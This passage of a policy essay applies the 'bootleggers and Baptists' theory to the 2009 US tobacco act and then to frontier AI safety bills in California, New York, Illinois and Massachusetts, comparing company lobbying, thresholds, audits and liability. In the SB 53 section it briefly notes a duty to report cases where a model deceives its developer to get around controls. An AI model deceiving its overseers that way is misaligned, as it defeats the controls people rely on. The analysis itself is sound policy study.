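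|---|---|---|
| New products | No review for products on sale by 15 February 2007 | FDA review of newer products |
| Advertising | Limits that make it harder for smaller brands to grow | The FDA's 1996 limits, and power to add more |
| Flavours | Menthol stays legal | A ban on other flavours, and power to restrict menthol later |
| Nicotine | No ban on cigarettes and no requirement of zero nicotine | Power to reduce nicotine and other harmful substances |
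| State laws | States can't set their own product standards, except for fire safety | States can restrict sales and more kinds of advertising |
| Scientific advice | Three non-voting seats for the industry on the advisory committee | A committee that reviews proposed rules |
| Packaging | – | Large graphic warnings, and no more "light" or "mild" |

### Whether the bargain was worth its price

Health advocates disagreed about the deal, much as AI safety advocates later disagreed about companies' proposals for regulating AI. Supporters could point out that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that no federal agency could make the companies change their products. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine concluded that existing measures, such as taxes and smoking restrictions, would reduce smoking somewhat further, but that larger and more lasting reductions would need stronger federal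 regulation. Supporters believed they could get such regulation only by compromising with the industry. Similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, but neither had become law. The FDA could deal with menthol later, but waiting for a better bill would cost lives.

Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued against the law in *Compromise or Capitulation*. They argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. They also expected the company to use the law to repair its image and reduce its liability for the harm cigarettes do. A 1998 Philip Morris paper had suggested that the government should take on the job of keeping smokers informed of the risks.

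Their argument relied heavily on two earlier compromises. In 1965 health advocates got warning labels on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. The labels also gave the companies a defence when smokers sued. In 1970 advocates got cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to balance them with free anti-smoking messages, which had been affecting viewers more than the advertisements had.

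Glantz and colleagues' best argument was that the health groups could have reopened the negotiations in 2009 but didn't. The two sides had settled the main terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. By 2009 the country had a president who favoured public health measures, and in May an appeals court upheld a ruling that the tobacco companies were racketeers.

The House passed the bill by 298 votes to 112, so at least 93 members would have had to switch sides to defeat it. That margin suggests there was room for a tougher bill. But Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had endorsed the bill that passed, and nobody can say how many votes a bill would have lost if the company had opposed it. A tougher bill would also have had to get past a possible filibuster in the Senate. Glantz and colleagues could cite one clear victory over the industry in Congress, the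 much narrower ban on smoking on airliners.

### Cigarettes after 2009

Some of what the health groups won has yet to take effect. Cigarette companies sued over the graphic warnings, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. The FDA issued a new set of 11 in 2020, and more lawsuits followed. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that another appeals court upheld a delay in August 2026, finding that the FDA had probably exceeded its authority. The FDA proposed banning menthol cigarettes in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

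The share of US adults who smoke still fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2022, according to government surveys. But it had been falling since the 1960s, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes may all have contributed, so the decline is weak evidence that the Act reduced smoking.

The market shares are just as hard to interpret. Philip Morris still sold a little under half of American cigarettes in 2023, and Reynolds had bought Lorillard in 2015. This is roughly the frozen market its rivals had warned about. But Philip Morris's share had already been close to half for several years before the Act, when it could advertise more freely.

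### E-cigarettes and the cut-off date

No e-cigarettes were on the American market before 2007, so they could not normally use the easier paths. An e-cigarette needs a full application even though it produces no smoke, while a cigarette that was on sale in January 2007 needs no permission. Congress may not have planned this. The Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA decide whether to cover anything else. In 2016 the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes and other tobacco products.

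Yandle and three co-authors saw a new coalition behind the FDA's decision to regulate e-cigarettes. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Adler, summarised the argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Altria and Reynolds had both supported the FDA's proposal, and the cigarette companies stood to gain because regulation would make e-cigarettes less attractive compared with cigarettes and reduce competition among e-cigarettes, which the big companies also sold. Reynolds, which had called itself a victim of the 2009 law, was now one of the bootleggers. *Baptists, Bootleggers, and E-Cigarettes* (Adler, Morriss and colleagues, 2016) added that the rules might harm public health, because e-cigarettes seem much less dangerous than cigarettes and may help smokers quit.

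The four authors disclosed in a shorter version of the article that the e-cigarette company NJOY had paid them for a study of the market. They said NJOY did not control their conclusions. NJOY was then an independent company with a financial reason to oppose the FDA's rule, so the rule's opponents also included a potential bootlegger. A critic replied in Notice & Comment's *E-Cigarette Regulation* that the authors' theory had gone further than the facts supported.

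The early years after the rule don't fit their argument well. The FDA let e-cigarettes that were on sale by August 2016 stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it extended the deadline to 2022. By March 2019 the head of the FDA was describing an "epidemic-level rise" in e-cigarette use among young people. Health groups sued, and a federal judge cancelled the extension and eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020. So for 11 years after Congress passed it, the Act did little to protect cigarettes from the e-cigarettes already on the market.

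FDA review then became a serious barrier. By the deadline, companies had applied to sell 4.8 million products, most of them e-cigarettes. The FDA later rejected millions, mainly flavoured ones. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) counted 45 authorised e-cigarettes and 26 authorised nicotine pouches (small bags that users place under the lip) by July 2026. Until May 2026, every authorised e-cigarette was tobacco or menthol flavoured.

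Sweet flavours attract teenagers, so under the public health test the FDA wanted evidence that a flavoured e-cigarette helped more smokers quit than a tobacco-flavoured one did. Without that extra benefit, nothing would offset the additional young users. NJOY and Juul met this requirement with their menthol e-cigarettes.

In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried them were much more likely to quit cigarettes completely, but that the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that they did not need to outperform it, because users must unlock each device and few young people were likely to use it.

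The cost of applying probably favours large companies. One manufacturer complained that the FDA's proposed 2021 application rules contained nearly 100 information requirements, more than for a prescription drug. In June 2026 a Florida federal court stopped the FDA from blocking sales of one brand of nicotine pouch. It found that the agency had probably acted illegally by requiring expensive tests without studying their effect on small businesses, as Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says* reports.

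But a rule raises a rival's costs only if the rival obeys it. Many foreign manufacturers, particularly in China, never applied and sold their products in the United States anyway. This left Altria and Reynolds like the large firm in the first section's example, whose small competitor is exempt from the rule. In 2025 both companies announced that they would start selling products whose applications were still pending.

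### The old partners in court

In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would generally not act against e-cigarettes and pouches whose applications had passed its preliminary checks. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that some enforcement officials had learned of the policy only the night before. The FDA finalised the policy days after tobacco executives had lunch with President Trump, according to a New York Times report reposted in SEATCA's *Public health groups sue to block federal flavored e-cigarette policy*. Two days before the lunch, Reynolds had given $5 million to a political fund backed by the president. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the donation bought the policy. Some smaller companies also benefit, and the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured e-liquid, has asked to defend the policy in court.

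The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and several of its partners from 2009 sued in July to overturn the policy, arguing that the Act requires review before a product goes on sale. In September, by contrast, two Altria subsidiaries sued the FDA to strike down its 2021 application rule. They were Helix, which makes pouches, and NJOY, which Altria bought in 2023. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that Reynolds has asked to join their suit.

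The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026) lists some that have been pending for more than 2,270 days. In another case, the FDA took 179 days to reject a set of applications because they included an old version of a form. Helix and NJOY insist they still support rigorous review before sale and object only to the delay. They may mean it, because quick, strict review would suit a company that can afford good applications and whose competitors don't file any.

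The FDA has had mixed results in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements for flavoured e-cigarettes. But in August 2026 an appeals court held that the FDA's repeated refusals of such products amounted to a new rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

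Altria's change of position fits Yandle's view that new technology can undo a regulatory bargain. In 2009 Philip Morris made most of its money from products that needed no review, so a slow FDA mostly hurt other companies. Altria now has new products waiting for approval. Cigarettes on sale by February 2007 remain exempt from review, and neither lawsuit challenges that exemption.

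## Frontier AI laws in California and New York, 2024 to 2026

Two California bills on the safety of advanced AI are better evidence than the tobacco law of how much a company's support matters. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that most of the large AI companies opposed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had endorsed. New York's law at first resembled the bill Newsom vetoed, but its final version was more like the one he signed.

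### What SB 1047 would have required

All these bills apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The final text of Wiener's first bill, SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

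Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy it controlled. The developer would also have had to publish a "safety and security protocol" explaining how it would test for and prevent critical harms. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

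The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required developers to get an outside audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and find out whether they meant to train a covered model.

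The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer with an unusually good protocol might therefore have raised the legal standard for its competitors.

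### Who took which side

The bill's Baptists were mainly AI safety groups, other advocacy groups and researchers. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, and its director said in the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that Big Tech had put profits over the public interest for decades. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was a vocal supporter, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

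Elon Musk also endorsed the bill. It would have applied to his company xAI, but also to OpenAI, which he had co-founded and was suing at the time. He had also been warning about the dangers of AI for a decade, so it is hard to say whether he better fits the role of bootlegger or Baptist.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the bill. OpenAI (2024) marked its letter "oppose" and said it supported federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in a statement (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). Some academics opposed it too, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

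Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made an argument close to Yandle's in a letter to Wiener. It wrote that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel, which would benefit big tech. It added that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train their models, so the threshold would not protect them.

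The point about the threshold was reasonable, but most of the biggest tech companies were lobbying against the bill. If it had favoured them as much as Andreessen Horowitz thought, some of them should have wanted it. The firm also expected the bill to hurt companies it had invested in, which makes it a potential bootlegger on the opposing side.

### Anthropic's letters

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support SB 1047 only if a long list of changes were made. It thought the state should require companies to publish a safety plan but let them decide what the plan contained. In its view, before any harm occurred, the state should step in only if a company failed to produce or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan should count against the company in court.

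Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know what worked. Its own plan had taken months to write, and the company still found many ambiguities when it applied the plan to a product launch. This is a serious argument, but many of the changes Anthropic requested would also have reduced its obligations. For example, it wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and narrower protection for whistleblowers.

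Wiener amended the bill in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a backer of the bill, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main powers to an existing agency. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for all of these changes, though it had wanted the state to keep less power than it did.

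Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause and the new regulator's wide discretion, so Anthropic was not alone in asking for those changes. The clause on the quality of protocols is better evidence of Anthropic's own influence, because it was central to Anthropic's proposal, while Andreessen Horowitz objected to liability of any kind.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote favourably to Newsom about the bill but did not endorse it. The company said the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the burden. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline and the checks on cloud customers, and worried that the state might handle the audits badly.

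### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

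Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later, since that bill also covers only the largest models and places its main duties on fewer companies. His other reasons are more consistent with that decision, because SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements on each developer and followed an expert report he had commissioned. But a veto message is a public justification, so it is poor evidence of how much the companies' opposition influenced him.

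### SB 53

Fei-Fei Li and two others led the expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report's emphasis on transparency perhaps gave Wiener the "green light" to add similar requirements to SB 53, which he did in July.

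Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. OpenAI and the trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* noted. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The table compares the two bills and shows what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. It uses the final text of the second bill, from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

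| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models costing over $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Published; contents up to the company | Published; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published and followed; must cover set topics, but the company decides how |
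| Release of dangerous models | State acts only on imminent catastrophic risk | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | – | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | – | Every year | None, but developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Liability for catastrophes | A poor plan counts against the developer | Included | No new liability |
| Checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | Dropped |
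| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees only | Contractors and unpaid advisers also protected | Protects employees who work on severe risks |
| Largest penalty | – | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic got several things from SB 53 that it had failed to get in 2024, such as the 15-day deadline. But it lost the stronger incentives, such as liability, that it had called essential. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that under a law that required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 does penalise a company that breaks its own safety plan, but a company can avoid the penalty by writing an undemanding plan.

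Only SB 1047, which Anthropic never endorsed, contained the clause comparing a developer's protocol with its competitors'. That clause would have benefited the most careful company most, which counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals. But SB 1047 would also have exposed Anthropic to larger penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the penalty for a first violation that did harm could have reached $100 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

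### Whom the $500 million threshold exempts

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But it does not have to publish a safety plan or summaries of its risk assessments, and the law's civil penalties apply only to developers above that revenue threshold.

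A start-up that raises $1 billion and spends it all on training a model, but has no revenue yet, is therefore exempt from most of the law. SB 1047 would have covered it in full. The law still covers a small subsidiary of a large company, because the threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

The laws on power plants and cigarettes were stricter for newcomers than for established producers. SB 53 is roughly the reverse, with stricter rules for large developers than for small ones, so large developers can't gain much from it by driving out small competitors. This could change, because a state department will review the thresholds every year from 2027, and the legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers might need regulation in future. If large developers start lobbying to lower the threshold, that would be a better reason to suspect them of using regulation against smaller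 competitors.

### Turning existing practice into law

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, had promised to do so. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill would turn such commitments into law and so create "a level playing field". But Wiener had also described SB 1047 as codifying existing commitments, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. SB 1047 still failed, so codifying existing commitments can't by itself explain why SB 53 succeeded.

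SB 53 makes those voluntary plans enforceable. A large developer must follow its plan, and if it changes the plan significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also requires some things that companies had not generally promised. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls.

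A company that already does most of this has little to add. It can even include the required transparency report in the "model card" that many developers publish with each new model. Some large companies were less careful and have more to do. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and a tracker of the Seoul promises that gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse. These results are the best evidence for calling Anthropic a bootlegger, since they suggest that the law would burden its large rivals more than Anthropic itself.

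The difference in compliance costs between careful and careless developers is probably too small to give the careful ones much advantage. If compliance cost a careful developer $1 million a year and a careless one $10 million, the extra $9 million would be 0.18 percent of revenue for a careless developer with $5 billion in revenue. These costs are also largely fixed, so they are unlikely to raise prices. The careless developer could also avoid spending the $10 million by writing a plan that requires very little.

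The law could also benefit a careful developer by making it harder for a rival to quietly abandon its safety measures to release a model sooner, although the rival could still do so openly. A modest law might also head off a stricter one, as DuPont hoped the Montreal Protocol would. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained its support by saying that developers like itself should be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, and it praised the law for leaving them flexibility in how they do it. Each of these motives would lead to the same endorsement.

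The safety groups got much less than the legal duty to prevent catastrophes that they had sought in 2024. The law instead requires companies to publish a plan and keep to it. It is not yet known whether this makes AI safer, because the law took effect only in January 2026 and the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, and Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the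 bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original and amended versions.

| Subject | Original act | Terms from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and $100 million in total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
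| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections | No specific protections |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

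Hochul and the legislators copied much of the new wording from SB 53, but New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. It has the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had objected to in California. Large developers must also register with the new office, disclose their owners and pay a fee towards the office's costs. The office can add further reporting requirements by regulation, a power that California's law does not give to any agency. If companies try to influence the law now that it has passed, as Peltzman would expect, they can lobby the office.

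The removal of the whistleblower protections is the oddest cut. Hochul wanted to bring the act into line with California's law, but that law protects whistleblowers, so her aim can't explain the removal. CSIS calls such protections effective and cheap, and considers their removal a missed opportunity. It isn't clear who asked for them to be removed.

OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law around the time Hochul signed it, while calling for federal legislation. But a campaign group whose funders include OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz later spent $8 million to defeat one of the law's sponsors in a congressional primary, according to a Politico report reposted by Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53.

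### Did company support make the difference?

The three bills appear to fit Yandle's claim that moral advocates need a business partner. SB 1047 failed with firm support from only one major developer, Musk's xAI, while SB 53 became law with Anthropic's endorsement. RAISE passed without company support and lost much of its force before it took effect.

The legislatures didn't need a company's support to pass any of these bills. The California Senate first approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Two governors made the decisions that mattered, which is very little evidence for a general theory.

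In both states, company support came after legislators or the governor had weakened the bill's duties, or at about the same time. A weak bill is easier for a company to support and for a governor to sign, so the support may have made no difference to whether the bill became law. The same doubt arose over the liquor stores in Sharp County, Arkansas.

The expert report is probably the best alternative explanation for Newsom's change of mind. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 drew on recommendations from his own experts. Anthropic cited the same group when it endorsed the bill, so the report may have led to both its endorsement and Newsom's signature. But the report does not explain why the final law has no audit requirement. According to CSIS, the report proposed that outside experts evaluate models. Wiener added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, after the report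 came out, but it was later removed.

New York also dropped its audit requirement, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. The removal of audits in both states is therefore the clearest sign that companies shaped the details of these laws. Companies that opposed a bill may have influenced this as much as the one that endorsed SB 53, since a legislator who wants to quiet opponents will look first at the clauses they dislike most.

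Wiener had also learned from SB 1047 which clauses drew opposition. The shutdown requirement was one of the bill's most controversial parts, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared contains it. Anthropic had told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters were slow to remove needless burdens. If Wiener acted on that criticism, he would have written something like SB 53 whether or not he expected a company to endorse it.

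Federal politics had changed as well. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and then dropped it, and in December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed RAISE soon after that order. Matching California's law let her answer the complaint that companies faced different rules in every state. But the order can't explain why California had already dropped the strictest parts of SB 1047.

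In California and New York, the bills that won company support were also weaker, so a strict bill with company support would help to separate these explanations. Illinois came closer to such a case in July 2026, when it enacted a bill, supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires yearly outside audits.

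## Rival AI companies behind rival bills in Illinois and Massachusetts

In the spring of 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the Illinois audit law, they were on opposite sides of another bill in the state. That summer they disagreed again over a bill in Massachusetts. Both companies train frontier models and face much the same rules, so the clauses they disagreed on are good evidence of what each one wanted.

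### A liability shield in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

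To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so the bill removed liability mainly for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the company's testing and precautions, and nobody would have checked it unless a case reached court. A company could also qualify by following another state's similar rules, so one that already complied with California's SB 53 might have had nothing more to do. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* had proposed much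 the same idea to California in 2025, with federal and global guidelines in place of state rules. The resemblance suggests the clause suited OpenAI, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports both companies' reasons. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters. Victims could have sued a negligent developer over an accident that killed 99 people, but not over one that killed 100.

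Two liability scholars told Munis that the bill asked too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get almost complete protection in return for very little. A shield with demanding conditions might improve safety by giving companies a strong reason to meet them, but SB 3444's conditions were too weak for that.

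The shield would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so Anthropic seems to have opposed it against its own financial interest. But a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may want to keep liability, because it expects those rivals to pay more of the damages. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing the bill, which experts already thought was unlikely to pass and which never left committee.

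### The audit law

Anthropic had supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Both companies eventually supported SB 315, which the legislature passed in late May. According to the Daily Herald, the House vote was unanimous and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

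SB 315 resembles SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but adds an audit. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the law and its own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Daily Herald reports that amendments to the bill addressed the concerns of Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI Project, a safety group. They clarified who can act as an auditor, what an audit must include, and how auditors must protect a company's secrets. Legislators also made clear that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue, and they moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. In the final law, the later date applies to the audits and some other duties. The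 delay and the protection of secrets helped the companies most, while clear qualifications for auditors would appeal to anyone who wanted the audits to work.

Other technology companies still objected. TechNet, an industry group, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

The audits also leave the main weakness of SB 53 in place. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that they test each company against its own standards, so an undemanding plan is still easy to satisfy. Audits may even encourage companies to promise less, because each specific commitment gives an auditor another possible violation to find.

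NYU Stern attributes the loss of New York's audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The industry also lobbied hard in Illinois, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not join in, and the audits survived. This comparison supports the claim that moral advocates do better with a business partner, but it covers only two cases, and the politics had changed between them. By September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, legislators increasingly saw fighting the AI industry as a way to win votes.

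### The same document as a duty and as a defence

The safety protocol in SB 3444 and the safety framework in SB 315 are much the same document. Both explain how a company tests its models, what level of danger would make it act, and how it protects its models from theft. A company that doesn't publish this document breaks the law under SB 315 and can face a penalty, whereas under SB 3444 it would have broken no law but remained open to lawsuits.

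Companies can also use compliance with a legal duty as a defence, as cigarette makers did with warning labels. One Massachusetts proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, guards against this by stating that its duties do not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law. A company could still tell a jury that its compliance showed reasonable care, but compliance wouldn't end the case.

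### Two versions in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports on the findings, and enforcement by the attorney general. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

The terms Anthropic endorsed match Amendment 166, which Representative Mark Cusack offered to the House's economic development bill. It would have covered developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would have covered a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which California's law largely exempts. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million per violation.

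The House passed its bill in July without any rules on frontier AI. OpenAI's preferred version was probably the draft from the Senate's budget committee. If so, senators soon added much of what OpenAI had avoided. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated 23 July, requires a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and an independent evaluation of the models themselves at least once every 120 days.

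An evaluator has a different job from an auditor. It would see the developer's unredacted documents and most capable models, judge for itself how dangerous the models were, and publish a report on whether it disagreed with the company's own assessment. A company therefore couldn't pass by writing an undemanding plan. But Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The evaluations would have to improve safety in other ways, such as embarrassing a company or giving victims evidence that it had ignored a warning.

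OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. OpenAI also argued that frequent reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks, and that different rules in different states would cause confusion. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's general position. OpenAI accepts independent audits, wants states to copy one another's laws, and would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

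Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). This criticism is fair because the Senate's timetable would let evaluations begin in January 2027, while giving the attorney general a year after the law took effect to develop standards for evaluators. With an evaluation every 120 days, a company might undergo three before the standards existed. Amendment 166 would have delayed the first evaluation until July 2027.

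The table sets out who would pay for the main clauses in the two states and what each would do for safety.

| Clause | Who bears the cost | Who gains | What it does for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield (SB 3444) | Victims of a negligent catastrophe | All frontier developers | Produces some disclosure, mostly unchecked |
| Yearly audit (SB 315 and the Massachusetts Senate) | Large developers, especially those just above the threshold | Auditors, and companies that already keep their promises | Makes broken promises easier to detect |
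| Independent evaluation (Massachusetts) | Large developers, especially those new to outside testing | Evaluators, and companies that already use them | Gives a second opinion on how dangerous a model is |
| Public findings (Massachusetts) | Developers with poor results | Competitors with better results | Lets customers and legislators react |
| Penalties of up to $1 million (Amendment 166) | Companies that break the rules | Companies that would comply anyway | Discourages violations, though $1 million is little to a large developer |

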